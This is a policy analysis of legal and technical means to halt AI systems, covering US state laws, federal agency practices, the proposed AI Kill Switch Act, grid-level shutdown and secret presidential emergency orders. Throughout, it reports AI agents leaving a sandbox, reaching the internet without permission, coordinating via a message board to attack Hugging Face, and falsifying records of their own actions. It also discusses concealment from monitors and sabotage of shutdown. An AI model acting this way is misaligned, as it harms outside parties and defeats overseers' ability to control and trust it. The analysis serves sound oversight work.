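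Each research job that uses agents must now have an approved safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the work is safe enough to run. But in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described full safety cases as an aspiration and said that nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. An approved safety case therefore probably gives less assurance of safety than the name suggests.

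ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four outside firms, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, will work inside OpenAI with access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether the safeguards would catch them. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. These technical checks, made at OpenAI's invitation, could reveal that a halt system does not work, but the assessors have no power to order a halt.

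### What developers must report to California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a reporting limit of 72 hours.

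SB 53 might not have required a report of the July break-in. Its definition of a reportable incident includes loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. METR found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI could argue that the falsifications were small trials, aimed at an automated scorer during a hacking test. California could answer that ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking, not to elicit falsified records. The law's text allows both arguments, which is a poor result for a case in which 700 agents attacked an outside company.

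The deadlines would not have helped much either. OpenAI went public two days after the alert of 19 July, well within all of these limits. It had lost weeks before the alert, when staff saw the signs but did not treat them as an emergency. A deadline that runs from discovery does little to prevent that kind of delay.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If the developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company's voluntary plan can therefore become legally binding on it.

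California would find it harder to enforce a promise to halt that appeared only in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has a separate compliance document for SB 53 and the European Union's rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and keeps the Preparedness Framework partly for practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A company also has a reason to put its strictest promises in a document like the Preparedness Framework, because it risks a penalty for breaking the ones in its compliance document.

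California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The suit may lead to better safeguards, but the state filed it four months after the agents stopped.

### The US agencies' ten practices

On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The document calls the systems it covers "super intelligence", or SI. National Law Review describes it as the first government effort of its kind for risks from AI agents, although a draft NIST published in December 2025 had already suggested that organisations define in advance the conditions for "disabling AI autonomy", as the law firm Covington (2025) noted.

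The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A "near-miss" is an event that fell short of this but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Neither definition requires anyone to be hurt, so both are much wider than California's. The July break-in was plainly a control incident. The unauthorised internet access in late May probably was too, and an organisation that followed the practices would have escalated it then.

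The word "uninstructed" will cause difficulty because it excludes actions that the operator or "any adversarial source" told the agent to take, for instance through a hacker's hidden instructions. In July one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then went ahead when another agent on the message board gave it permission. If that second agent was an adversarial source, the first was following instructions and its action falls outside the definition. The sensible answer is to treat the agents as one group, which nobody had instructed to attack anything. The definition's reference to "one or more" agents supports this, but a company that wanted to avoid calling something an incident would have grounds to argue otherwise.

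The practices cover an incident from preparation to reporting. Organisations should assess the risk before starting a run, build ways to cut agents off quickly, and expect agents to find weaknesses in the controls. During an incident, they should shut down the affected agents automatically, pause similar ones and preserve the evidence. Before restarting, they should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it, and record the remaining risk they accept.

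That last step would have slowed OpenAI's restart on 7 July, but a replay alone might have falsely reassured OpenAI, because the agents escaped again through a different, previously unknown flaw. The advice to pause similar agents and investigate hidden communication between them would have helped more, because OpenAI would have had to learn what the message board was for before running the tests again.

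Everything in the document is voluntary, and the agencies state that it is not legal guidance. Frances Green, the lawyer who wrote the National Law Review article, expects the document to become the standard by which courts and insurers judge whether a developer acted reasonably. That is plausible, since judges often look to published standards in negligence cases. A company could then have to pay damages for ignoring the practices, but no official could use them to make the company stop a run.

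Green also identifies legal questions that a company should settle before an incident. The agencies want the company to keep model weights, logs and records of the agents' reasoning, but keeping them may conflict with privacy rules or with its normal schedule for deleting data. Sharing transcripts with victims may breach a contract's confidentiality clause. An investigation report may be used as evidence in a lawsuit unless lawyers direct the investigation from the start. Most of the legal review of a company's own plan will concern questions like these.

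### China's emergency plan and Australia's choice

China has instead started with general emergency powers that officials can apply to a new kind of danger. Its Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. During the response phase, governments may restrict the use of equipment, close premises and suspend business activities that could make the harm worse. The law also requires measures to be proportionate to the danger.

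The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 includes AI security incidents in this system, so officials are expected to prepare for them. The powers still come from the law, and an official who wanted to close a data centre would have to show that the events were serious enough to count as an emergency under it. General plans like this leave the detail to special plans for particular hazards.

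*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* found that the first two phases were the least developed for AI. The paper proposes to fill these gaps with frontier safety policies, under which developers test models for dangerous abilities before release and decide in advance what they will do at each level of risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one such policy. The events of July suggest that tests and monitoring should also cover models that a developer uses only internally, and that someone other than the developer should be able to determine that a threshold has been crossed.

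China requires a form of legal review before an emergency plan is used. Under the State Council's rules, the officials who examine a draft must check that it complies with laws and regulations and fits with related plans. These officials belong to the same executive that will carry out the plan, so the review provides no independent oversight. Still, none of the American arrangements for AI has an equivalent required step.

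In Australia, the question is whether AI needs its own crisis plan. This is no longer a remote concern, because an Australian government website was among the targets in the AI break-ins admitted after the Hugging Face case. The country's crisis management framework assigns lead ministers and agencies to different hazards. Officials could treat an AI incident as a cyber incident, which would suit a break-in but would be less suitable if an agent moved money or operated machinery without permission and nobody had attacked a computer. A separate plan would at least settle which minister was in charge, but officials would still need a statute before they could order a company to stop a model.

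### Who could act, and on what authority

| Plan or law | Who may activate it | Trigger | Binding force | Who reviews its legality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's halt procedure | Staff on call, or a monitoring system | A severe alert that staff cannot show to be false within 30 minutes, or a monitor's own decision | Internal rule of the company | The company's lawyers; no outside approval in advance |
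| Practices of NIST, NSA and CISA | The organisation running the agents | A control incident or near-miss | None; voluntary | Each organisation's lawyers |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody can order a halt under it; the developer must report | A critical safety incident | Binding duties to report and to follow the published framework | The attorney general and the courts, after a suspected breach |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nobody can order a halt under it; the developer must report | A critical safety incident | Binding duty to report | State authorities and the courts, after a suspected breach |
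| China's national plan and Emergency Response Law | The responsible level of government | An event serious enough to count as an emergency | Orders bind companies through the law, not the plan | Officials who examine the draft plan |

Suppose a developer in California discovers that its agents are on the internet, reports this within the deadline and lets the run continue because the results are valuable. The Office of Emergency Services could pass the information on but could not order the developer to stop. The attorney general could seek a penalty if the developer had broken its own framework, or ask a court for an order under an older, general law, which would take days at best. NIST and the NSA could recommend a pause.

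The federal government could try another export control letter, as it did in June, but that tool is poorly suited to this case because it restricts what foreigners may receive, and the run might involve only American staff and computers. The gap did no harm in July because OpenAI wanted to stop its agents as soon as it understood what they were doing. A plan that relies on the developer's cooperation would fail if the developer disagreed that there was an emergency.

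## The AI Kill Switch Act and the power to order a shutdown

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, order a company to stop an AI model. If Congress passed the bill, it would become a dormant statute. Companies would soon have to maintain the means of stopping their models, but the Secretary could order a stop only after finding that a listed kind of incident had happened.

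The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026) presented the bill as an answer to both of that summer's emergencies, the break-in and the Commerce Department's "awkward" use of export law against Anthropic. As drafted, the bill would have given the Secretary no clear power to act in June, and lawyers could dispute whether it would have given that power in July.

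### Which companies and systems the bill covers

The bill applies only to companies that meet three conditions. A company must operate a "covered technology" or a system that incorporates one, and it must offer that technology to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. Together with its affiliates, it must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. A covered technology is an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at prevailing US cloud computing prices. Companies that provide such a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

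The bill applies to companies that offer a covered technology to third parties, but its definition of that technology contains only a cost test. OpenAI would qualify through the models it sells, and a research model that it never meant to release could then count too, if it cost enough. This matters because an unreleased model did most of the damage in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) describes the bill more narrowly, treating covered systems as those that a company offers to third parties.

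New companies would have a grace period that the sponsors may not have intended. A start-up that released its first model in March 2027 would have no revenue from 2026, so the bill could not apply to it before January 2028, however dangerous the model was. The bill may also not cover developers who let anyone download their weights, since a download is not much like an interface or a hosted service. Even if it did cover them, they could not switch off other people's copies.

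The Secretary could correct some of this by rule, since the bill requires the Secretary to update both definitions within 90 days and then every year. The updates must take into account the burden on small firms, the systems' abilities and how developers make weights available. The bill does not limit how far the definitions may change, so the executive would decide much of the law's scope.

### What $100 million of computing buys

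Most AI laws measure a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. California's SB 53, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Kill Switch Act instead uses a sum of money, which must be converted into operations to compare the two thresholds.

Suppose that a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, which is about 40 per cent of the advertised maximum for Nvidia's H100, and that it rents for $2 an hour. The cost of 10^26 operations is then:

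- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69.4 million chip-hours
- 69.4 million × $2 ≈ $139 million

At that price, $100 million buys about 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so the bill's threshold is somewhat lower than California's. These figures are illustrative, and the result changes with the price and speed of the chips.

| Rent per chip-hour | Useful operations per second | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations for $100 million |
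|---|---|---|---|
| $1.40 | 4 × 10^14 | $97 million | 1.03 × 10^26 |
| $2 | 4 × 10^14 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| $3 | 4 × 10^14 | $208 million | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| $4 | 10^15 | $111 million | 9.0 × 10^25 |

The two thresholds are equal when the slower chip rents for $1.44. The bill refers to the "prevailing market price" but does not set a date for it. If the Secretary used the current price each year, an unchanged model could fall outside the law because chips had become cheaper, or come under it because a shortage had raised prices.

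Anthropic stated in December 2026 that it had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of its models released that year. The bill might still cover some of them, depending on what their training cost. At $2 an hour, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would cost $125 million and be covered, while one trained with 5 × 10^25 would cost $69 million and not be covered. Some of the most capable models of 2026 may therefore fall below a threshold that the sponsors meant for "the most powerful AI systems". This problem will grow if developers keep getting the same ability from less computing.

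The sponsors can point to the wording of the test, which applies to the computing with which a company "developed" the system. Development can include experiments, abandoned runs and the production of training data as well as the final training run. On that reading, many more models would pass $100 million. But a company with a model near the line would have good reason to dispute the sum before obeying an order, which could delay the response to an emergency. The Secretary could avoid this by publishing a list of covered models each year.

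### The off switch and its source

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to maintain the technical means to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The company would also have to report any covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

The section's title refers to a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". The term appears in *Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, on what a developer should do if a model proves dangerous after release. The paper draws on how cybersecurity teams respond to intrusions and describes how a developer can block certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove a capability, forbid certain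 uses or withdraw the model altogether. The bill does not cite the paper, but its similar list includes slowing a model down, disabling a capability, suspending or shutting down the whole system, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

O'Brien and his co-authors wrote for developers who would choose the corrections themselves. They covered only models that a developer serves through an interface, because restrictions on freely downloadable models are largely unenforceable. The bill would let a government order such corrections, which requires more precision about who must be able to carry out each one.

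Lieu's office says the bill would "authorize and establish" a graduated response, but the text only requires the Secretary to *consider* making companies build one. The Secretary could decide against it after considering it, and require only the four basic measures. An emergency order may demand any proportionate action, including a slowdown, but a company can carry out only the measures it has built. Unless the rules make companies prepare partial measures in advance, a limited order could turn into a full shutdown, as one did in June.

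### Four kinds of incident

The Secretary could issue an order after determining that one of these had occurred outside testing:

1. sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
2. conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
3. concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
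4. a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights

Only the trigger for deaths and damage requires any harm, and the others are very broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test so that its work looks finished has arguably pursued an unintended goal, and may also have concealed an action from a monitor. Read literally, the bill would require large developers to report such lapses constantly, and would let the Secretary issue an order over any of them. It has no equivalent of the degrees of loss of control that Stix and colleagues proposed to prevent false alarms. The main safeguard is that the ordered action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This would protect a company from a shutdown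 over a deleted test, but only if a court could review the order in time.

The power is narrow in one respect, because the Secretary can order a shutdown only after an incident has occurred. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the bill mentions credible risk only in the passage on graduated measures that the Secretary must consider. If intelligence officers learned that someone was about to use a model to release a pathogen, the Secretary could not order a shutdown on that ground alone. The other triggers are broad enough to partly offset this limit, since a model that is slipping out of control will often hide something from a monitor before it hurts anyone.

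The bill does not help with a case like June's, in which nobody had shown that Fable 5 had caused harm, hidden anything or resisted a shutdown. Officials might have argued that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend. Anthropic would have replied that Amazon's researchers were conducting structured testing, which the bill excludes. The Commerce Department could still have used export law, which the bill does not repeal or limit.

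### One order, from hour 0 to day 60

Suppose that the bill is law, its rules are in place, and the Secretary orders a developer to stop inference on its main model.

| Time | What happens | Is the model available? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determines that a covered incident has occurred. | Yes |
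| Hour 0 | The Secretary issues the order. As soon as practicable, the company must preserve the weights and operating records, notify users and confirm that it has complied. | No, once the company complies |
| By hour 48 | The company may petition the Secretary to reconsider. | No. The petition does not suspend the order. |
| By day 7 at the latest | The Secretary has five days from the petition to decide. Silence counts as refusal. | Only if the Secretary relents |
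| By day 60 | The company may ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review the order. | Only if the court suspends or overturns the order |
| After day 60 | The court has no deadline for its judgment, and the order has no end date. | Only if the Secretary or the court ends the order |

The 60 days run from the order, so a company that waits for the Secretary's answer can lose a week of them. The bill does not require a company to petition the Secretary before going to court, so it could file on the first day. Judges can suspend an agency's order under their general powers while they consider a case. But they would have to weigh a security finding against the company's losses within hours or days, possibly without seeing all the evidence.

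The company might not see the evidence either, because the bill would not require the Secretary to provide it. Anthropic complained in June that it had received no written evidence. The Secretary would have to send Congress a report setting out the incident, the determination, the measures ordered and the company's name. That improves on June, when members of Congress had to write letters asking for reasons, but the report has no deadline and would come after the shutdown. The consultation before the order is also a weak check, because neither the Commerce Secretary nor the intelligence director could veto the decision.

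The most serious flaw is that a shutdown order has no end date. If the developer repaired the fault on day 80 and outside testers confirmed the repair, both the 48-hour period for a petition and the 60-day period for going to court would have passed. The developer could ask the Secretary to lift the order, and perhaps challenge a refusal as a new decision, but the bill gives it no right to an answer. It might also argue that the order was proportionate on the first day but no longer is. An expiry clause would remove the need for such arguments. If each order lapsed after, say, seven days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, the government would have to show that the danger remained.

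A company that ignored an order would risk a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. Other breaches, such as failing to maintain the shutdown capability, would carry a penalty of up to $2 million a day. For a company just above the revenue threshold, 25 days at the higher maximum would equal about a year's qualifying revenue. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to go to court.

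However, a "technical defect" that leads to a breach does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This exception applies to the whole section, including emergency orders. If a developer's switch failed on the day of the order, as OpenAI's reportedly did in September, the developer could take almost a month to repair it and owe nothing. The exception makes sense for late reports, but Congress should remove it for emergency orders.

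### Whether the bill would have reached the July break-in

Broadband Breakfast asked in November whether the bill would cover an incident like Hugging Face's. Under the bill, an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI said the July events happened during an internal evaluation.

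The argument for excluding them is that the whole episode was one test. OpenAI had told the agents to break into software, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Nothing in the bill provides that a test ends when an agent leaves its sandbox. The definition of red-teaming requires a "controlled environment", but the bill attaches no such condition to "other structured testing", and courts often assume that lawmakers leave words out on purpose.

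The argument for including them begins with the fact that Hugging Face's live service, where the harm occurred, was not part of any test, and its owner had not agreed to take part. "Other structured testing" most naturally means controlled testing of the same general kind as red-teaming. The exclusion lets developers provoke bad behaviour safely without having to report every instance, and that reason no longer applies once an outside company is under attack. If the exclusion still applied, a developer could avoid the law by calling a badly contained run a test. Lieu's office also named the break-in as one of the problems the bill addresses, though the same sentence refers to future incidents in which a "deployed" model goes rogue, which slightly supports the opposing argument.

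The Act is better read as covering the break-in, but OpenAI's lawyers would have had enough of an argument to delay an order. Congress could remove the ambiguity by adding that the exclusion ends as soon as a system acts on a computer outside the test.

Even if the bill did apply, an order would have come too late to prevent the attack. The agents' conduct probably met the trigger for loss of control by 8 July, when they reached the internet, and the trigger for concealment if their falsified records had misled a monitor. But the Secretary would not have known then, because OpenAI linked its own runs to the break-in only on 20 July. Its report would have been due by 4 August, six days after it shut down the last version of the model.

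The reporting duty might have done more. In late May, an OpenAI team had found agents that were on the internet without permission. If that discovery had started the 15-day reporting period, Homeland Security would have had a report by mid-June, almost a month before the attack. But the model would have had to meet the cost test, and somebody at OpenAI would have had to recognise what the team had found, which nobody did.

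The words "has occurred" would also have helped the government after July, because they cover incidents that have ended. The Secretary could have kept the research model switched off until OpenAI showed that its repairs worked. A power over restarts would also have been useful before OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. But "has occurred" would allow an order long after the danger had passed, which is another reason to give orders an end date.

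### Why the government could not simply cut the power

An order to a developer achieves nothing if the developer refuses or no longer has control. People then tend to suggest cutting off the electricity. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials could legally do this quickly. They placed it last on a ladder of six responses because it is the least precise and most costly. The final column below compares their ladder with the Kill Switch Act.

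| Response | Who carries it out | Could the bill compel it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and monitoring the system | Developer, or the company using the model | Only partly, through the duty to report incidents |
| Disconnecting it from networks and cancelling its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | Yes, if that firm meets the bill's tests |
| Shutting down the model | Developer | Yes |
| Shutting down the building where it runs | Data centre operator | Only if the operator itself runs a covered system |
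| Forcing others to cut its network connections | Internet and data centre firms | Mostly no |
| Disconnecting the site from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator or government | No |

Officials would need the lower half of the ladder if a developer was unwilling or unable to act, if its systems had been compromised, or if people could not agree in time that control had been lost. Colgan and colleagues warn that these failures might occur together, because a capable system working against its overseers could cause them.

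Their example is a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The agent breaks into hundreds of organisations and feeds the firm false records. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent. The Kill Switch Act would probably fail here too, because the firm is unlikely to earn $500 million from the model and the data centre operator only rents out space. The Secretary could send an order to the developer, but the developer could not shut down the agent unless the rules had required it to keep a switch in every copy it licensed.

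Cutting the power would be physically as well as legally difficult. Officials would first have to find the right building, and a finished model can run at many more sites than could have trained it. Data centres also have backup power, which kept them running in two recent cases after they lost grid power. Colgan and colleagues think that if private firms would not cooperate, the realistic way to get a shutdown would be through a court, and that cutting grid power would be a weak last resort. They limit this conclusion to a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. In a far worse emergency, officials might disregard the legal obstacles, and if a system could move to other computers faster than anyone could issue an order, cutting the power to one site would not stop it.

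They criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. This is partly fair to the Kill Switch Act. The bill makes developers maintain a switch and requires the Secretary to verify by audit or inspection that a company has obeyed, but it has no plan beyond the covered companies.

*AI Kill Switches* (2026), a guide by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that a shutdown can act on a chip, a data centre, a network connection or a user's account, and that a different party may control each. Before issuing an order, officials should know where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Homeland Security could prepare much of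 this before an emergency by keeping a tested list of contacts and available measures for each covered model.

### Who should hold the power

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The Kill Switch Act clearly gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, though the same Secretary also rules on the company's petition. The bill is less definite about what would be shut off, because "shut down such technology" could mean one version of a model, every product built on it or the copies that other firms run. The objection is strongest on justification, because the Secretary does not have to meet any particular standard of proof and three of the four triggers require no harm.

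Twelve days before Klaassen and Frazier's article, Lieu presented the bill as a targeted measure that would not dictate how companies build models or stop them from doing so, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. "If it goes rogue or if it's got capabilities you did not expect", he said, people must be able to turn it off. His defence answers a different complaint, that the bill would hold back American AI, and does not make the triggers clearer. It adds to the confusion, since an unexpected capability is not a covered incident unless the system conceals it. The sponsors' better argument is that officials will act in an emergency anyway, as they did in June, and that a statute with a named decision-maker and a route to court is better than a borrowed power.

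The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that compulsory switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was an American encryption device of the 1990s with a built-in way for officials to read messages, which critics feared others would exploit. The comparison is only partly apt, because under the Kill Switch Act officials would send an order for the company's own staff to carry out, and would get no direct access to its computers. Developers that run their own models can already switch them off, but a switch that extended to copies on customers' machines would be a tempting target for attackers, and the bill contains no binding security standard for it.

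Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that even a legitimate order could disrupt the work that depends on a model. The bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the possibility of moving users to a backup when writing the rules, but not when issuing an order. At that stage, only the requirement of proportionality would require the Secretary to consider the effects on hospitals and banks.

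Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates would rather require monitoring than a shutdown mechanism. Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that Gates said AI systems cannot yet seize computers on their own and resist being shut down. The July agents did seize computers, but OpenAI could stop them once it noticed, which supports Gates's emphasis on monitoring. However, monitoring cannot help if a developer sees the danger and carries on.

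Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a rival bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would have required developers to install a means for people to shut a system down, but left the decision to use it with companies. The Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track the bill on 16 September, and Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a bill of the same name in the House eight days later. Requiring the ability to stop a model is the less controversial half of Lieu's proposal. It would be useful even on its own, because a company can comply with a government's shutdown order only if it has a way to stop the model.

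### The bill after the November elections

As of late November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins. If Congress doesn't, the bill will lapse and somebody will have to reintroduce it.

The bill's prospects are better in the new Congress than they were in July. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 18 November House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post. The bill also has Republican support beyond its co-sponsor. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, has backed the idea of requiring developers to maintain a kill switch.

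President Trump may be a larger obstacle. Before the election he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority, and he has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member voted, the Democrats would need the votes of 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

In early December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) listed a kill switch among Democrats' leading proposals, along with safety standards, independent evaluation and compulsory incident reports, but found no clear consensus on which would reach a final law. Lawmakers also disagree about whether federal rules should override state rules. The Kill Switch Act would not stop states from making their own shutdown rules, and some have started. In September, Oregon's governor ordered officials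 to consider a kill switch for certain AI systems that the state buys, which Oregon can require in its contracts without waiting for Congress.

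## Draft emergency orders held in secret for American presidents

The US executive branch keeps a set of finished emergency texts that hardly anyone outside it has read, whereas anyone can read the AI Kill Switch Act and argue about its triggers before Congress votes on it. Officials draft these texts, called presidential emergency action documents (PEADs), in advance so that a president can sign them as soon as a crisis comes. They consist of executive orders and proclamations, which are orders ready to sign, and messages to Congress, which only make requests. There were about 56 PEADs in 2017.

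### From the nuclear satchel to a standing collection

In 1956 Arthur Flemming, who ran the Office of Defense Mobilization under President Eisenhower, asked government agencies to plan how the government would keep working through a nuclear war. He also asked them to draft documents for the president to sign in a crisis, according to *Presidents and the ‘Nuclear Football’* (Burr, 2025). These included a proclamation of national emergency, arrangements for a censorship office and orders suspending habeas corpus, a detainee's right to have a judge decide whether the detention is lawful. By June 1958 the agencies had nearly finished a set. A military aide accompanying the president carried the set in a locked satchel, later known as the "football", along with papers on the use of nuclear weapons.

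In June 1965 a White House official looked through the draft orders for General Chester Clifton, President Johnson's military aide. According to the White House's *Memorandum for General Clifton* (1965), the Office of Emergency Planning had last reviewed them in 1962. Eisenhower had approved only a few of them, and neither Kennedy nor Johnson had approved any, although Johnson travelled with them.

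The official agreed with the Attorney General that a president's actions in a crisis should be legal, but thought that "the primary necessity is to insure the essential actions be completed" before something happened to the president. That priority is understandable if missiles are minutes away, but it is a reason to check the texts early, when a check causes no delay, and the official did recommend a full review. It would be a poor reason to skip legal checks in an AI incident like the one at Hugging Face, which developed over weeks.

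In *The Presidential “Football” From Eisenhower to George W. Bush* (2023), the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, published records in which other officials called the documents "badly out of date", of "doubtful legality" and "even illegal". The records also cover the Carter administration's efforts to revise the documents.

The present collection is newer than those papers. The Department of Justice told Congress in its *FY 2018 Performance Budget* that its Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which advises the president and federal agencies on the law, first prepared the series in 1989 and updated it in 2008. The George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (2018) holds a collection of draft emergency directives, which fits the 1989 date because Bush took office that year. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reports that the number of documents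 grew from 48 to 56 over roughly two decades. Officials under President George W. Bush added eight, which would account for all the growth.

The executive branch classifies the whole collection as Secret, but an individual document becomes unclassified once the president signs it.

### What is proved and what is inferred

Nobody has published the text of a PEAD. What the public knows comes from other official papers that describe the documents, and most of the detail concerns the Cold War. According to the Brennan Center, earlier versions did the following:

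- authorised the detention of "alien enemies" and other "dangerous persons" within the United States
- suspended habeas corpus by presidential order
- provided for several forms of martial law
- issued a general warrant to search and seize people and property
- set up military areas like those of the Second World War
- authorised censorship of news reports
- stopped production of the Federal Register, the official journal in which the government publishes its orders
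- declared a state of war

Officials had good reason to worry about legality. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe the particular place to be searched. The president could not change either rule by signing an order, however carefully staff had drafted it.

Evidence about the later documents is much thinner. The George W. Bush Presidential Library's *Binder* (2022) consists largely of sheets marking where archivists removed a draft. The sheets show that a typical file had a summary, a draft order and comments. A two-page order from February 2005 had nine pages of comments, so somebody gave it serious attention, but the sheets do not show whether the comments were about the law. Another file held a presidential message and a joint resolution, which both chambers of Congress must pass. At least one draft therefore seems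 to have been a request for Congress to act rather than a claim that the president could act alone.

| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The government had about 56 PEADs in 2017. | The Justice Department's budget request | Proved |
| Early versions covered detention, habeas corpus and censorship. | Official papers from the Cold War | Proved for that period only |
| One or more PEADs rely on section 706 of the Communications Act. | Notes and lists from the Bush review | Very likely, though the texts are secret |
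| A PEAD on habeas corpus still existed in 2008. | A memo about revising a document after a Supreme Court opinion | Likely |
| A more secret set deals with the armed forces. | The near absence of military matters from the released papers | Speculative |
| A current PEAD would let the president switch off the internet. | The broad wording of section 706 | Speculative |

William Arkin, an expert on the documents, suggested that a more secret military set exists. He may well be right, but gaps in an incomplete release are weak evidence of what was left out.

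### The review of 2004 to 2008

In 2004 senior staff in the George W. Bush administration began a general review of the documents, which they revisited in 2006 and 2008. The Bush library later released more than 500 pages about the review and withheld another 6,000 as classified. The Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President’s Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) reconstructs the review from the released pages.

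An internal memo of June 2008 is the most useful of these pages for judging the legal review. It lists a document in the Justice Department's area that OLC was still revising "in light of recent Supreme Court opinion". The Brennan Center concludes that this was *Boumediene v. Bush*, decided that month, which held that prisoners at Guantanamo Bay had a constitutional right to challenge their detention. No other recent ruling seems to fit. From this, the Center infers that the Cold War orders suspending habeas corpus had survived in some form. This inference is less certain, because a document that only set out how to detain people would also have needed changes after *Boumediene*.

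On either reading, the review responded to a change in the law, as reviews of held plans must. The executive's lawyers noticed a new judgment and took the draft back within weeks, though how they changed it is unknown. Officials added eight documents during the review, and the Brennan Center found no sign that they withdrew or cancelled any.

The officials also looked at other legal powers that the documents might use, and highlighted a 1978 law that lets the government restrict travel on US passports because of war, armed hostilities or imminent danger to travellers. For at least one document, they cited the national emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Such a declaration makes available the powers in more than 120 provisions of law, so a PEAD could rely on an emergency declared years earlier for a different reason.

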